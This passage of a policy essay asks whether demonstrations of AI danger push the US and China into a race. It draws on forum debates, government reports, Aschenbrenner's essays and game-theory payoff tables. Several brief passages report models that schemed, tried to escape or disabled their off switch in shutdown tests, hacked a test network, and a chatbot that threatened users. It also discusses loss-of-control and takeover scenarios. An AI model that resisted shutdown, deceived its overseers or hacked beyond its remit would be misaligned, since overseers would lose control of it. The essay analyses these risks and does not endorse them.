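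His most useful point for judging demonstrations is that people learn little from a shock. Officials have to get many things right to respond well, and he thought this often takes years. A warning shot might only make them more afraid. An official who already thinks of AI mainly as a contest with China would still think of it that way, but with more fear. He placed more hope in slow explanation, such as a podcast that became popular with AI researchers.

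He also gave rough odds for a hypothetical warning shot in 2023, assuming that AGI would otherwise arrive in 2050 with a 1% chance of going well. He thought there was an 85% chance that the warning shot would have no major effect, a 12% chance that it would make the situation a lot worse, and a 3% chance that it would make it a lot better.

He called these probabilities "super unreliable", and they are one person's guesses. The 12% covers all his reasons together, so it is not an estimate of how often fear leads to racing. He was also thinking of a disaster that kills hundreds of people. A laboratory demonstration would probably cause less panic, and its presenters have time to explain what it means.

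### "Dangerous" or "powerful"

A short online essay from 2023 put the worry more simply. Its writer recalled that when Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned people about powerful AI years earlier, many listeners concluded that it was dangerous and nobody should build it, but a few concluded that it was powerful and they had better be the ones to build it. The writer blamed those few for the race between companies. Campaigners for a pause in AI development were now taking the same warning to politicians, and the writer expected governments to split the same way, with worse results because governments have more power to do harm.

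The writer favoured a pause and thought the campaign might gain a few valuable years, but gave it only about even odds of doing more good than harm.

The comparison with companies is somewhat persuasive, because a small minority of listeners was enough to start the race among them. How the comparison applies to states is less clear, because the outcome there depends almost entirely on what the US and Chinese governments conclude.

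One reader replied that the companies already had enough money and talent to end the world, so it was too late to worry about starting a race. The reader thought the chance that governments would work towards a non-proliferation treaty outweighed the risk that they would join the race. Someone answered that attention to AI could still increase and do more harm, and that a treaty would buy a few years at most. The reader accepted that this was a matter of degree and said that a few years would be worth having. By the end they disagreed only about how much governments would speed up the race and how much time a treaty would gain.

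Around the same time, another forum user, who before ChatGPT had been slightly against talking to governments, proposed preparing them for a warning shot. Officials would have treaties drafted and ready to sign, and would try to dispel any suspicion that one country was using talk of catastrophe to hold another back. A reader replied that the best way to stop a bad guy with an AI was a good guy with an AI. The reader took a plan for stopping everyone as a reason to arm, though one comment proves little about officials.

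### The charge that safety advocates advertised the prize

Critics now say that this has already happened. In late 2024, after a commission that advises the US Congress proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, one forum critic blamed the safety movement. The critic wrote that the movement had tried since it began to convince people that superintelligent AI was imminent and immensely powerful, so it had little reason to be shocked that some of them ignored the warnings and saw its claims as a reason to build first.

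A defender replied that AI probably will be powerful, and asked whether he should lie about it. He thought its power would become obvious anyway as the technology arrived. He added that the critic could not blame everyone equally, because much of the movement had kept its views to itself or argued against speaking publicly about capabilities.

Critics repeated the charge in March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes the writer Casey Mock, who compares the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to a six-year-old raised on McDonald's commercials, with the AI safety community as the advertiser. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus largely agrees in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted the use of the company's AI for mass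 surveillance and for drones without human control, and that Hegseth then turned to OpenAI. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because people who warned of imminent AGI had helped convince the White House that language models were critical to national survival.

Both men are inferring Hegseth's motives, and neither quotes him or his staff about them. A defence secretary could want a useful tool without having heard any warnings about it. Marcus also assumes that the warnings greatly exaggerated what the models could do. That assumption was easier to defend in March than in December, after two models had broken into AISI's hardest test network in nearly every run. If the models are that capable, officials would want them even without the warnings.

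There is firmer evidence that ideas passed from people worried about catastrophe to people in power. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer in May 2026, names Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, among the people behind the 2022 export controls. After ChatGPT, policy circles in Washington came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Bostrom had popularised that phrase in a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the policy work it describes, so it has little motive to invent the connection. But the resulting policy was a set of chip controls, which is ambiguous evidence of racing.

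### Whether officials would have noticed anyway

All these versions of the argument assume that, without warnings, officials would have overlooked AI's power or noticed it much later. This was plausible in 2013, when AI had few striking results and even people who thought about the subject constantly could imagine governments overlooking it.

After 2017, it is much less plausible that demonstrations drew states into a race. That year China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer reports that American technology and defence circles took notice immediately. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions in government funding. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission called for the Pentagon to spend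 five times as much on AI, and the American export controls came a month before ChatGPT's release. So American officials had decided that AI mattered to national power before most of today's demonstrations existed.

Fewer of them believed that AGI was close or that it would decide the contest permanently. These beliefs spread after the release of ChatGPT, a commercial product rather than a warning, but they are still not universal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI, and in its five-year plan, released in March 2026, Beijing promises only to explore paths towards it.

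So the attention hazard is smaller than it was, but a demonstration may still teach some officials something that would make them race. Public plans may omit what Chinese leaders say in private. But if those leaders see AI as a widely useful technology like electricity, rather than a decisive one, then proof that one system could dominate all rivals might change their policy a great deal. Transformer quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and the magazine warns that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A Cambridge anthology from the Bennett School (2026) likewise challenges the description of AI as a zero-sum competition.

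Even without demonstrations, these officials would soon learn what AI can do from products and incidents. Another participant in the forum debates argued that governments see AI systems as powerful guns that also make money. After an incident, such a government would guard its systems more closely and buy more of them. It would have no reason to fear that the systems might act on their own unless someone had explained this risk beforehand.

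## The case that the race has other causes

Deliberate warnings, such as a researcher showing officials a model that resists shutdown, may do little to start or slow the race if officials would learn about AI's power from products and incidents anyway. On this view, the United States and China race because they are rivals, because companies gain from it, and because both governments see what they could win or lose each time an impressive product comes out.

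If the race has other causes, American arguments for racing should rest on China and money, with little reference to tests in which a model deceived someone, hacked a network or acted by itself. The documents and speeches of 2024 and 2025 are a fair place to check this because they came before the hacking models of 2026.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the proposal that one critic blamed on the safety movement. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, the commission asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project a rating that puts it ahead of other work. According to MeriTalk,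 the proposal was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations.

The commissioners argued that whichever country leads in technologies with a first-mover advantage will tip the balance of power in its favour and benefit for decades. They cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. They also wrote that China was developing AI for unmanned vehicles, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare", and that its technological progress might weaken deterrence in the Pacific. But they judged that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power.

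The chapter's abstract, findings and recommendations cite no test in which an AI system deceived, hacked or acted by itself. In explaining China's motives, the commissioners mention two demonstrations, neither of which was a warning. These are the victory of Google's AlphaGo over China's best Go player and the release of ChatGPT, which they say surprised the Chinese AI industry.

The same chapter covers quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, and the commissioners use much the same reasoning for each. They wanted to compete over batteries even though nobody had shown officials that batteries could escape human control. This is good evidence that rivalry can produce a call to race without the influence of safety researchers. But the commissioners proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, not for batteries. To put AGI first, they had to believe that it was achievable and unusually valuable,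 and people worried about catastrophe had helped to spread that belief in Washington. So a warning could have influenced the proposal without being mentioned in it.

The timing also limits what the absence of these tests can prove. The commission drew on a hearing from February 2024, before Palisade's chess and shutdown experiments came in 2025. The commissioners evidently did not need evidence of control failures to favour a race, but their report cannot show how they would have reacted to such evidence.

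In a later interview, an Axios (2025) reporter asked two of them about the worry that humans could lose control of AGI. Commissioner Michael Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He agreed that there were risks along the way that people would have to confront. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, said he would be more concerned about complacency while China surged ahead than about light regulation.

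When Kuiken was asked whether anyone could control AGI, he answered by saying who should own it. People who think warnings are irrelevant can point out that he knew of the danger and that it changed nothing. Critics of demonstrations can cite the same answer as an example of how easily an official turns a danger into a reason to reach AGI first. But he had proposed the project before this interview, so his answer is better evidence that the worry didn't restrain him than that it led him to race.

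Commercial interest is harder to separate from rivalry. Kuiken expected the project to run through contracts with AI companies, as the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had worked through industry. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, defended the proposal by arguing that early adopters of a technology can shift the balance of power. He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. Some of the people who argued for a race therefore had ties to businesses that could gain from one, though this does not show that Helberg was insincere.

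In March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission still based its argument on industrial competition. Its paper *Two Loops* (2026) warns that open models need less computing power to run, so Chinese factories can use them to gather valuable industrial data even if American export controls keep the best chips out of China.

### DeepSeek, Paris and the Action Plan

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model whose reasoning Palisade later showed to officials. Axios asked the two commissioners whether the release had made them feel more urgency. Kuiken said that when he first suggested the AGI project, he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress might surprise them at any time. Schriver said the timing was "really quite helpful" because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

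Both men treated R1 as support for policies they already favoured, so their reactions are a poor guide to how it affected officials who had no firm view of AI beforehand. Those officials are the people a surprise would be most likely to influence.

At an international AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). He also said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, spy on people, capture foreign data and spread propaganda, and he cautioned European allies against working with them. In these passages, the danger comes from the people using AI. He does not cite a model that deceived its makers or acted by itself, and the closest he comes to hacking is his mention of captured data.

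In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He objected that the old safeguards were onerous and threatened American technological leadership, and Abiri reads the new order as tying deregulation to the aim of outpacing China. The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July. Evidence about dangerous models that emerged in those six months may have influenced the plan, but the administration had already chosen dominance as its goal.

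Rivalry with China made restrictions on AI harder to defend in Washington, but arguments that invoked it did not always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it did not become law.

### What companies told the White House

The administration invited comments before writing the plan. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examined the comments from AI companies and found that the companies had adopted a national-security case against regulation. He calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight because it believes speed will make it more secure.

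His evidence is strongest for OpenAI and Google. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." It wrote that state laws could weaken both the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google described a global competition that policy would decide, and asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models in favor of one national framework focused on security. Each company presented its proposal as a way to help the country beat China, but the proposal would also have saved the company trouble.

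Amazon was vaguer, saying that technological dynamism and open markets best served the country's security. Anthropic supported American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. Anthropic was therefore arguing for more of one kind of government oversight, so Abiri's description fits it less well than the others.

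Technology companies were arguing that restricting them would help China before chatbots became popular. Abiri cites notes for Senate testimony in 2018 in which Mark Zuckerberg called American technology companies a key asset and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. At a Senate hearing in 2023, the industry's leading trade group said that excessive regulation would give authoritarian nations an advantage. Since Facebook used the China argument against a break-up that had nothing to do with dangerous AI, companies would probably have used it against AI regulation even if no one had demonstrated a danger.

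One of Abiri's examples fits the theory badly. In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He also argued that an American pause would only hand AI's power to adversaries. He made the danger part of the case for continuing to develop AI, and his company had an interest in continuing. Khlaaf and Myers West add that AI companies influence policy in ways that the United States does not normally allow its science advisers to do.

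Abiri shows what the companies said, but not that they persuaded anyone. The companies may have been telling officials what they already wanted to hear. Trump had ordered a plan for AI dominance about six weeks before Anthropic and OpenAI submitted their comments, and politicians of both parties were already calling for American leadership. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden asked for safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI.

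Something similar may be true in Beijing, though Abiri concedes that the evidence is circumstantial because China's leaders deliberate in private. Xi Jinping was telling the Politburo to seize the high ground in core AI technologies by October 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. They evidently wanted the industry to grow faster but remain under their control.

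### COVID-19 as a rehearsal

If rivalry and profit drive the race, even a frightening incident might not stop it. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res (2022), tested this idea on the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2021 he had urged people who worried about catastrophic risks to push governments towards sensible policies on biology, as practice for AI. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

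Soares thought this should have been comparatively easy. Governments often pay for the research, few scientists do it, and no large industry depends on it. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and even if it did not begin in a laboratory, it showed what an escaped virus could do. Yet by October 2022 he believed campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI has far more money behind it, and the argument that it will cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He saw little reason to expect governments to act on AI if they would not act in this easier case.

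He considered the reply that sympathetic advisers would be more senior by the time of an AI disaster. He saw some merit in it but doubted that good advisers change much. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, was similarly pessimistic in his rough odds that a warning shot would have no major effect.

Pandemic spending is another example. Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's Build Back Better bill. One observer thought the funding's supporters had enough connections in the administration to get it onto the agenda, but not enough power to protect it from competing interests. A frightening event can draw officials' attention to a problem without giving its advocates enough power to secure funding.

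Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, thinks people may not agree that they have had a warning at all. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* he argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens, so people can see the same event and draw opposite lessons. One may conclude that disaster came close, while another concludes that the safeguards worked or that there was never much danger. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to being convinced by any particular event.

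Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. It threatened to kill users or report them to the police, which people found funny because it could do neither. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible, treated the threats as a bug to patch. Users made jokes and songs about Sydney and got used to it. Gwern compares this with industrial accidents, where investigators often find a long series of earlier faults that workers learned to ignore because they had caused no harm.

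Soares later extended the argument to laboratory tests. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists models that cheated, schemed and tried to escape in experiments, and says that humanity responded with "a collective shrug". It also imagines a terrorist attack with a biological weapon made using AI. AI companies could then say that the real problem was bad people with AI, and that they must hurry to build a better defence. People could disagree about whether even such a clear disaster was a reason to slow down.

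### When governments did respond strongly

Readers objected that Soares was drawing a large conclusion from one case. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, replied that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. He thought this might justify about a 10% hope that governments would act sensibly on AI, especially after warning shots. Others mentioned the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, the destruction of most chemical weapons, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Someone elsewhere added the work to prevent computer failures in the year 2000 and the American programme to track asteroids. In both cases, governments acted before any disaster.

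Kaj Sotala, another reader, recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons were not very useful in modern war, and industry could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals. The nuclear case is more impressive because many states had reason to want the bomb, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept their own weapons while pressing smaller countries not to build any. With AI, the two leading powers would have to restrain themselves. These examples show that governments sometimes act on a danger, but they give less reason to expect restraint over something as profitable as AI.

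Soares's own case has also weakened. The United States stopped funding gain-of-function research in 2014, after an uproar over it three years earlier, but later let the moratorium lapse. A note in *If Anyone Builds It* says that by 2025 the American government again seemed inclined to stop funding it, though other countries had done little to coordinate. So "approximately nothing" was partly premature, at least about the United States. A five-year response would still be slow for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

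The attacks of 11 September 2001 are harder to reconcile with the view that shocks change little. The American government responded with enormous force, some of it against Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that some officials had already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Soares and Yudkowsky hope that prepared officials could use a small AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence.

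But in 2024 and 2025 the officials with plans ready in Washington mostly wanted to beat China. If a shock strengthens whoever is already prepared, an AI disaster in those years might well have produced a faster race. One of Soares's readers similarly noted that after scientists persuaded Western governments that the atomic bomb was dangerous, the governments hurried to build it. The pandemic suggests that a frightening event may not restrain governments, but it doesn't show that such an event won't make them race.

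### Is a product a demonstration?

One objection to treating DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that demonstrations do not matter is that its release was itself a demonstration. It showed American officials how much a Chinese model could do, and they took it as a warning without being told it was one. ChatGPT had the same effect on China's AI industry two years earlier. If ordinary products can affect a race, it would be odd if an official test showing the same abilities could not.

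The objection is right, and it leaves the narrower claim that safety researchers' warnings added little to the race of 2024 and 2025, because governments could already see AI's power in commercial products. R1 also provoked Washington more than a comparable American test would have, because it was evidence of China's progress. But the Manhattan Project proposal came two months before R1, so R1 could at most have strengthened a case for racing that already existed.

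The narrower claim applies only to information governments would have got anyway. Governments can seldom learn from products whether a model would resist shutdown, and they may not learn how well it can hack either. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, officials had to rely on the company, its chosen partners and AISI's tests to learn what the model could do.

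## Whether trying to win is the right response to a dangerous capability

Advocates and critics of demonstrations mostly agree that a race would be bad, but disagree about whether demonstrations help cause one. Others think an official who sees a dangerous AI system and decides that her country must have it first has understood the evidence correctly. On this view, a demonstration that leads to racing has not backfired.

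Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this view in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays he released in June 2024. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's claims of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends less on when AGI arrives than on what it would do for the country that has it.

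### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Aschenbrenner expects events to push the government into action. In his essay *IV. The Project*, he recalls that almost nobody in the United States took COVID-19 seriously in late February 2020. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had committed more than 10% of GDP. He predicts that leaps in AI will have the same effect, including "the first genuinely terrifying demonstrations", such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. He expects officials to then see AI as a decisive military technology, and the government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts like those it has with Boeing.

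He therefore agrees with the critics of demonstrations about what officials will learn from them, but he thinks the lesson is true. He describes his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a prediction helps bring about the dangerous world it describes, because it leads people to see AI as a matter of national security. Even if that is true, he could still be right about the advantage AI would bring and about what China would do.

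In another of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he explains why the United States should want to win. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If superintelligent systems could do a century of military research in under a decade, a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. He thinks the country with that lead might even defeat a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and better defences could stop its missiles.

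He did not think the United States could count on this lead, because China could build power stations faster and steal the algorithms that American companies had discovered. He also thought a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power, since perfectly obedient robots could replace the soldiers and police who might otherwise turn against him.

Aschenbrenner treats the risk of losing control of AI as a further reason to get ahead. He thinks developers may need to stop for six months at the most critical point, or devote much of their computing power to safety research. A country two years ahead of its rival could do this, but a country two months ahead would feel unable to slow down at all.

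He also argues that governments would be tempted to cheat on a treaty, because any government that believes AI is powerful enough to fear will also believe that falling a few months behind could be permanent. Building a few extra nuclear weapons in breach of the arms agreements of the 1980s would have gained little, since the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands, but a secret AI programme might give the cheater a decisive advantage. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the United States would share its peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

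Anthropic later made a related case with two scenarios for 2028. In the worse one, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use the best models for large-scale repression. The company thinks democracies already have a strong position and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up.

The weak point in Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is that the lead may be short. AISI's hacking tests of open-weight models, including Chinese ones, suggest a gap of only months. The gap may be wider in other skills, or for models that companies keep private. But if the lead is close to that short, the United States has little time to spend on safety. Aschenbrenner would presumably say that it must first tighten security and lengthen the lead. That means racing now to be careful later, and officials can always postpone the caution by deciding that the lead is still too short.

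However, she might not have to choose. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt. This is plausible for tests and reporting duties, so wanting to win is a poor reason to refuse them, but it is less plausible for a six-month halt.

### The Manhattan Trap

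Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main premises of the case for racing but conclude that states should not race. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. If so, China has as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one.

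A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that a limited strike would not bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman can think of only three ways for the racing state to avoid this risk. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no need to race. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, which would require a race too close to leave time for safety.

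This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the two-year lead he wants for safety would also convince China that it was about to lose. He expected strong incentives for a first strike and proposed his deal partly to prevent last-ditch attacks. But China would have to trust the United States to keep its promise of non-interference once nobody could force it to.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would give a decisive advantage should worry more about losing control of it, though they do not estimate how likely that is. A system that could defeat every army would threaten its own makers if it stopped obeying them. It would probably also have to appear suddenly, since rivals could match or sabotage a slow advance. Safeguards tested on weaker systems would be most likely to fail after a sudden jump, and a race would leave developers little time to invent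 new ones.

Katzke and Futerman argue last that whoever controlled the system would also have a decisive advantage over their own citizens, so a project meant to defend democracy could make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner replies that the American armed forces could already seize power, and that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. He proposes that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. But an AI force, unlike soldiers with consciences, would refuse an order only if someone had designed it to. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a hurried and secret project would leave time for that design work.

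This doesn't prove that holding back is safer, as one of their own examples shows. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. A government that regards domination and extinction as equally bad will go ahead, because it prefers a 10% chance of extinction to a 20% chance of either extinction or domination.

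Katzke and Futerman reply that the two countries can reduce the 20% by agreement. On these numbers, the agreement would have to cut it by more than half. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify such an agreement well enough, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see and would look different from ordinary civilian AI. They admit that verification would become harder if developers learned to train such systems on scattered computers or with much less computing power.

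They also admit that a treaty limiting AI in general is unlikely to work, since civilian and military systems are too hard to tell apart. This matters for the demonstrations officials have seen, because AISI's hacking results came from general models that people also use for ordinary programming. An official could support a ban on superintelligence and still want her country to have the best hacking model the ban allowed.

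### A worked example

A simple calculation helps show when danger is a reason to hold back. Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 40. But if either races, a disaster happens with probability p and leaves both with −100 instead. The table gives a state's average result from each choice.

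| Rival's choice | Own choice | No danger (p = 0) | p = 0.3 | p = 0.3, lone winner gets 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hold | Race | 100 | 40 | 110 |
| Race | Hold | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Race | Race | 40 | −2 | −2 |

With no danger, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 100 instead of 50 if the rival holds, and 40 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 40 each, though they would each get 50 if both held.

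When p is 0.3, a state that races alone has a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of −100, for an expected payoff of only 40, so it does better to hold if its rival holds. If its rival races, it should still race, because racing gives it −2 and holding gives it −30. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence puts states in this position.

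The change happens when p passes 0.25, but just above that point a state still has to be fairly confident that its rival will hold. At p = 0.3, it should hold only if it thinks the rival is at least 74% likely to do so. At p = 0.5, the required likelihood falls to 29%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification doesn't need to be as reliable when racing is more dangerous, though judging a rival's intentions is difficult.

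Now suppose officials come to think AI is more valuable, and the lone winner's prize rises to 200. At p = 0.3, a lone racer's expected payoff is 110, so racing is again the best choice whatever the rival does. It remains the best choice until p passes 0.5.

A single demonstration can change an official's estimates of both the prize for winning and the chance of disaster. She might at first put the prize at 100 and the chance of disaster at 10%. She then sees a system that is much more powerful and much harder to control than she expected, and raises her estimates to 200 and 40%. Her expected payoff from racing alone is 80 both before and after the demonstration. But if both states race, the expected payoff for each falls from 26 to −16. She has accepted everything the researchers told her about the danger, and she still has as much reason to race as before, although a race would now be far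 worse for everyone.

A demonstration makes an official more cautious only if it raises her estimate of the danger by enough to outweigh any rise in her estimate of the benefit of winning the race. Modest experiments such as Palisade's shutdown test have an advantage here, because a model that disables its off switch while doing maths problems does not look like something worth racing for. But an official may find this result easier to dismiss than a failure in a system that can break into networks.

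### How much the winner would get

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they revise them in three steps.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophic risks. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could make AI safer and reduce the risk of war. Only this last change gives a state a clear reason to show restraint when its rival does. The catastrophic risks alone do not give it that reason, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum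 apply them only when both sides race. Much of their case therefore depends on showing that the prize is smaller and cooperation more valuable than people who favour racing suppose.

They have substantial doubts about how much a country would gain by winning. Advanced AI might let it dominate a country that had only today's systems, but not one that was slightly behind. Catching up is often cheaper than leading, because a follower can learn from the leader's models or steal them. They report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-equipped state spies.

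Aschenbrenner would answer that a lead of a few months could be enough. If AI systems took over AI research and rapidly improved themselves, a small lead might become a huge one before the rival could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this possibility is less attractive than it seems, because people would be most likely to lose control of AI systems during such rapid progress. A state that does not control its own system has no advantage over its rival.

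They also argue that winning would not end the danger. Even a perfectly obedient AI could help a small group seize power, or could gradually take over so many decisions that people no longer governed themselves. Preventing either outcome would require laws and institutions, which change slowly. A state that races also gets less use out of its safety tests, because officials who learn that a system is dangerous may feel unable to stop building it.

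They take no position on the hardest question, which is whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They call this scenario unrealistic, because no state is bound to race and one state's restraint makes the other's more likely. They also thought in 2025 that no race to AGI had yet begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and talent still flowed between countries.

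A supporter of racing can reply that a state does not need to be certain its rival will race. In the worked example at p = 0.3, the state should race if it thinks the chance of that is above about 26%. China has published a plan to lead the world in AI, and many security officials would put the chance above 26% on much less evidence than that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a state can influence its rival's choice, but an official who already suspects the rival may not want to risk being the first to hold back.

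### Deterrence instead of a race

Another proposal does not depend on trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is a matter of national security, but they oppose a project to win the race to build it. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

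"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects the idea that the great powers will pause voluntarily once tests find that a model can hack or act autonomously, because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities". If this is right, a test result meant to stop a programme gives the armed forces a reason to continue it. The paper adds that without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on.

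Hendrycks and colleagues think an American Manhattan Project would be just as unrealistic. China could see the site from space, and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens. China would not wait to find out whether the Americans would dominate it or lose control of their system. They also warn that officials in a race might accept far more risk than the builders of the atomic bomb did. When scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

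*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals will prevent a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect spying and covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and in the extreme case strikes on its data centres. The paper says this threat already exists, because building a huge data centre underground to protect it would add years to construction and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

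In the worked example, deterrence reduces what a lone racer can expect to win. If a sabotaged project is worth nothing, a state does better to hold once the chance of sabotage passes one half, even with no risk of disaster. Its officials can accept this reasoning without trusting the rival or believing that AI might escape control. For a security establishment that doubts both, the threat of sabotage is a more natural reason for restraint than a shutdown experiment.

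But it is unclear when a state should act on the threat. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that sabotage helps only if rivals can detect some level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. This would be hard. If the hacking models' skill came as a by-product of general improvement, for example, a rival could not easily have known which training run to stop.

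Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage would mostly delay AI development, since better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers manage with smaller data centres. If projects became too secure for covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left, and a mistake about what a rival was building could start a nuclear crisis. They do not know whether deterrence would make the world safer overall.

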